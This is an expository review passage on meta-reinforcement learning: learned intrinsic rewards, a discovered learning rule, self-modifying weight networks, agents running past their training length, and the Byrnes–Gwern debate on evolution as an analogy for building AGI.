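Meta-training usually produces a policy. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used it to produce a reward function. They distinguish *extrinsic* reward, which defines the task, from *intrinsic* reward, which only helps the agent to learn. Each of their agents starts with random weights and has a "lifetime" of many attempts at a task. A recurrent network receives the history of that lifetime and outputs an intrinsic reward at every step. Two updates then run at different levels:

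$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta_k),\qquad \max_\eta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_{t+1}\right].$$

On the left, the agent's weights $\theta$ change to raise $J_\eta$, the expected intrinsic reward in an attempt. On the right, the outer loop adjusts the reward network's weights $\eta$ so that agents collect more of the task's own reward $r$ over a lifetime of $T$ steps.

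The learned reward captured a good deal about how to explore. In a set of rooms with a hidden goal, it led agents to places they hadn't visited until they found the goal. In another task, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values for each lifetime. Always choosing C earns 0.25 per attempt on average, while always choosing the better of A and C earns about 0.40. The learned reward led agents to try A and C in the first few attempts, then choose the better one, and to avoid B throughout.

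In a third task, A and C swapped values every 250 attempts. Shortly before a swap, the learned reward for the agent's current habit turned negative. This made the agent's choices less predictable, and the agent recovered faster after the swap.

Zheng and colleagues also used the finished reward function to train new kinds of agent. It worked for agents whose left-right and up-down controls were reversed, and for agents with four extra diagonal moves. It also worked with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and had not been used to train the reward function. RL² did better in the original setting, where it could use its skills from the start, but adapted poorly to the reversed controls. The reward function transferred better because it scores changes in the agent's position, whichever action caused them.

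The new agents updated their weights using only the learned reward, but the network that produced it still took the task's reward as input. Zheng and colleagues report no test that withheld the task's reward, so their results don't show that the agents could do without it.

Withholding the reward would probably hurt performance more in some tasks than in others. In the three-object task, an attempt ends when the agent touches any object, so the network would have no information about whether A was worth more than C. Its best option would be to send every agent to C. In the rooms task, an attempt ends early only if the agent reaches the goal, and the network also receives a signal when an attempt ends. It could in principle use that signal to locate the goal, though it might need retraining to do so. The agent in *Value Internalization* trained without the original reward, but its own reward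 predictions sometimes misled it.

### A discovered learning rule

Zheng's co-author Junhyuk Oh later led a larger project, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which a program learned the whole update rule. The program trains a population of neural-network agents in environments such as Atari games. A separate network, the meta-network, serves as the learning algorithm and determines how the agents' experience changes their weights. The outer loop repeatedly estimates how a small change to the meta-network would affect the agents' learning, then makes a change that should improve it.

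The rule improved as Oh and colleagues added training environments and computing power. It eventually outperformed several human-designed algorithms, both on the benchmarks used to train it and on some that were not.

After training, the discovered rule is a fixed program that researchers can apply to a new agent in a new environment without the outer loop. It still needs the new environment's reward, because it is designed to turn that reward into useful weight changes. In a game that never awarded points, it would have no information about which behaviour to strengthen. Frozen bandit networks also depend on reward, but the discovered rule changes the agent's weights, so the agent can keep its progress when its activations are reset.

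### Networks that rewrite their own weights

Storing experience in weights sounds like a way to make learning last, but it depends on when the weights are reset. Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, built MetODS, a network that changes some of its own weights at every step. Its input is the current state, the last action and the last reward. It passes this input through its changeable weights, then adds to each weight an amount proportional to

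$$\alpha_{ij}\,v_i\,v_j,$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the activities of the two units that the weight connects. The outer loop sets each $\alpha_{ij}$, which determines how readily that connection changes. The network repeats the cycle several times per step and mixes in earlier versions of its activities and weights.

With only 20 units, MetODS solved a version of Harlow's task, learning from the first presentation which of two values earned a reward. Its weights changed most when it received a reward or a penalty. Chalvidal and colleagues also tested it in mazes where it could see only the nine squares around it and only its reward input showed when it had reached the target. Each visit to the target earned 10 points and moved the agent to a random place. The table shows the average total after training on the smaller maze.

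| Agent | 8-by-8 maze | 10-by-10 maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| MAML | 15.0 | 5.8 |
| RL² | 77.7 | 28.1 |
| MetODS | 86.5 | 34.9 |

Scores varied widely, with a reported spread of ±46.8 for MetODS in the smaller maze, so its lead over RL² is uncertain. A larger maze also takes longer to cross, which would lower the score of even a perfect searcher.

In a robot-arm test, MetODS kept its modified weights over ten 500-step runs on the same task. Those runs were all part of a single episode, and MetODS starts each new task from its initial weights. What it learns is therefore as temporary as what RL² learns, even though MetODS stores it in weights.

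Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, prove that a network can in principle do the same things whether it stores what it learns in its weights or in its memory. For any network that rewrites all its own weights, a network with fixed weights and a large enough memory can behave identically. The fixed-weight network keeps the first network's weights in its memory and updates them there.

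Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, went further than MetODS by making the update rule itself part of what changes. From each input, their weight matrix $W$ produces an output, a learning rate $\beta$ and two vectors called a key and a query. The matrix then changes according to

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t-\bar v_t)\otimes\phi(k_t).$$

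Here $\bar v_t$ is what the old matrix returns for the key $k_t$, and $v_t$ is what it returns for the query. The function $\sigma$ keeps the learning rate between 0 and 1, and $\phi$ rescales the key. The update moves the response to the key towards the response to the query. Since the same matrix also produces the next key, query and learning rate, each update affects later updates.

Irie and colleagues tested whether such a network could cope with a sudden change. It classified handwritten characters and then photographs, with five classes of each. It received the correct label one step after each image. Its accuracy was 20.9% on the first photograph of each class, which is about chance, 46.0% on the second and 58.0% on the tenth. The network adapted to the new images without a restart, but it had the help of correct labels, which are more informative than rewards.

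Ordinary training also had to supply the matrix's initial values. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same kind of matrix, describes these values as encoding the "seed" of the self-modification algorithm. Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to do without this training too. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, starts with a random network that can rewrite all its weights, then repeats three steps:

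1. Choose a version of the network from a pool, favouring versions with a higher average reward.
2. Let it act for some time while it rewrites its own weights.
3. Add the resulting version to the pool.

On a bandit with one arm that always gave a reward and one that never did, the method found a network that always chose the rewarding arm after about 40 rounds. Adding random noise to the weights and keeping the best result worked just as well. But in a pole-balancing task, performance improved faster with self-modification than with random noise. Kirsch and Schmidhuber think this is because the method selected networks that were better at improving themselves, as well as better at balancing.

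This system comes closest to lasting learning because later versions inherit the modified weights, but it still depends on reward in two ways. First, reward determines which version runs. If every version earned zero, selection would favor none of them, and harmful changes would survive as easily as useful ones, much like the drift caused by uninformative weight updates. Second, the network uses reward as an input. When the two arms swapped at random times, networks that received the reward adapted, while those that did not receive it failed to. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their selection step amounts to a simple outer loop.

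### Running past the training length

An agent that runs indefinitely will eventually have a longer history than any it had in training. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this case. It compares a model trained on histories of 300 steps, or about 10 attempts, with one trained on histories of 1,500 steps, or about 50 attempts. Both then made 50 attempts at the SafeDarkRoom task, with up to 1,500 recent steps in their context. Higher return and lower cost are better.

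| Training history | Return, attempt 10 | Return, attempt 50 | Cost, attempt 10 | Cost, attempt 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0.834 | 0.532 | 1.148 | 4.664 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.751 | 0.980 | 2.384 | 0.617 |

The model with short training was ahead at attempt 10, but it got worse with more experience of the task. By attempt 50, its return had dropped by more than a third and its cost had quadrupled. Longer training prevented this in the 50 attempts tested. Fifty attempts is roughly the length of the longer training histories, so the result doesn't show how the model with longer training would perform at attempt 500.

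Designers could instead limit the context to the length used in training, but the agent could then no longer use older evidence to adapt. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a window that carries over from one attempt to the next and drops the oldest information first. A model with a context length of 200 did worse on two navigation tasks than one with a context length of 400.

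Language-model agents face the same limit. Lin and colleagues say that a context window of 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words) was the main limit on the length of the agents' interactions. A recurrent network has no context window to fill, but it can still receive inputs it did not see in training. Wang and colleagues trained a bandit network on 100-pull games and gave it the pull number as an input, so pull 101 would have been new to it.

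*Tape* (2026), a benchmark based on simple rule-driven patterns, doubled the time limit from 32 steps in training to 64 at test. The success rate of an agent based on the meta-learning method PEARL fell from 7.4% to 7.0% on familiar rules, and from 4.8% to 4.1% on unfamiliar ones. The other agents showed similar drops. Because the agents rarely succeeded at either length, this is only weak evidence of decay.

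The table compares the main systems on all three requirements.

| System | Own measure of success | Learning that lasts | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward (Zheng and colleagues) | Partly; task reward is still an input | Until a new agent starts with random weights | Open |
| Discovered rule (Oh and colleagues) | No; uses the environment's reward | In the weights of the agent it trains | Open |
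| MetODS (Chalvidal and colleagues) | No; reward is an input | No; starts again on each new task | Open |
| Self-referential matrix (Irie and colleagues) | No; receives correct labels | Through a change of images within one run | Open |
| Fitness monotonic execution (Kirsch and Schmidhuber) | No; selects by average reward | Yes; later versions inherit the changes | No fixed training length |

### The comparison with evolution

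People are the best evidence that a learner can meet all three requirements. A child who touches a hot stove learns from the pain to avoid it, without needing a score from anyone else. The lesson can last for life, and people go on learning for decades. Natural selection built the capacity for pain over many generations, but it doesn't act on each lesson. As Gwern writes in the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, evolution "plays no role at 'runtime'".

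In this comparison, selection is the outer loop and an animal learning within its lifetime is the inner learner. Unlike most meta-trained agents, animals don't receive the quantity they are selected for, reproductive fitness, as an input. Many of the events that determine it are rare, and some happen after the animal has died. Selection therefore favoured bodies that produce more immediate signals, such as pain. RL² receives its training reward as an input at every step, so there is little pressure for it to develop a substitute. The learned reward function of Zheng and colleagues is closer to the biological case, because the outer loop shapes the signal that the agent learns from.

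Steven Byrnes accepts that evolution and the brain have this two-level structure but doubts that it is a good model of how people will build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks). In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he defines the analogy by three claims: people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one; the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people don't understand the result; and the inner algorithm is an AGI by itself, with the outer one switched off. Byrnes thinks AGI could fit any two of these claims but is unlikely to fit all three.

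Byrnes argues partly from history. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds but designed their aircraft themselves instead of breeding them by automated selection, and people also designed the well-known learning algorithms. He thinks this makes sense because automated search suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms run slowly and rest on a few simple principles, so they suit human designers.

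He also argues that the search would take too long. If each candidate had to learn about the world from nothing, a single run might take months, and the outer algorithm could make only a few changes in a decade. Programmers could save time by carrying knowledge over between candidates, but they would then have to design its format, which would make them the lead designers again. A learned algorithm would also run inefficiently. For example, a network that needed a working memory might implement it clumsily with matrix multiplications, even though the chip it runs on already has fast memory.

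Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the source code of a training program and learning within a lifetime to the training run. On this view, the human equivalent of a weight update happens all the time, and freezing the weights would produce something like a person with amnesia.

Byrnes concedes that the evolution analogy could hold in one case, where the outer algorithm builds a learner that starts with broad knowledge and can keep adding to it on its own, much like the self-sustaining learner in question here. He has two doubts about this case. First, programmers would have to solve the same problem twice, because both the outer and inner algorithms would need to build up an understanding of the world. Second, training a model to have knowledge competes with training it to acquire knowledge, because a model that already knows what is in a biology textbook gains less from learning how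 to read one.

Bandit training avoids this conflict because the answer changes every episode, unlike the facts in a textbook. Byrnes thinks evolution avoided it because a genome is far too small to hold an adult's knowledge. He also notes that GPT-3, an early large language model, could work some things out with its weights fixed, but that its limited context kept it from adding to its knowledge indefinitely. The experiments on training length support this concern.

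His historical argument is weaker now than it was in 2021. He wrote that, as far as he knew, attempts to learn a learning algorithm from scratch had not led to state-of-the-art results. The rule that Oh and colleagues discovered has since beaten several human-designed algorithms. This result shows that automated search can do more than adjust a few settings, but it doesn't refute him, because people still chose the space of rules that the outer loop could search.

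Gwern's essay offers a reason to keep an outer loop, though it was not a reply to Byrnes. A business could run with bankruptcy as its only feedback. That result can't be faked, but it contains very little information about which of a billion decisions were good. Daily sales figures are much more informative, but a manager who pursues them may still ruin the company. An outer loop uses the slow signal to shape the fast one, which combines the advantages of both.

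Gwern's main example is a DeepMind system from 2018 that learned to play capture the flag in a video game. Each of its 30 agents learned from internal rewards for events in the game, such as capturing a flag. Across matches, a second, outer process replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones and changed the copies' internal rewards and settings. Byrnes could accept this example, because people wrote the learning algorithm and the outer process only adjusted its rewards and settings. He and Gwern disagree less than their titles suggest about whether two levels of learning are useful.

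The example also shows that an agent running alone loses the outer check on its internal rewards. If those rewards taught an agent to collect points while its team lost, the outer process would eventually replace it. Without the match results, the agents could keep learning from their internal rewards, but nothing would remove the ones whose rewards were misleading. People have the same problem. Someone born unable to feel pain still learns from everything else that feels good or bad, but natural selection does not restore the missing signal during that person's lifetime.
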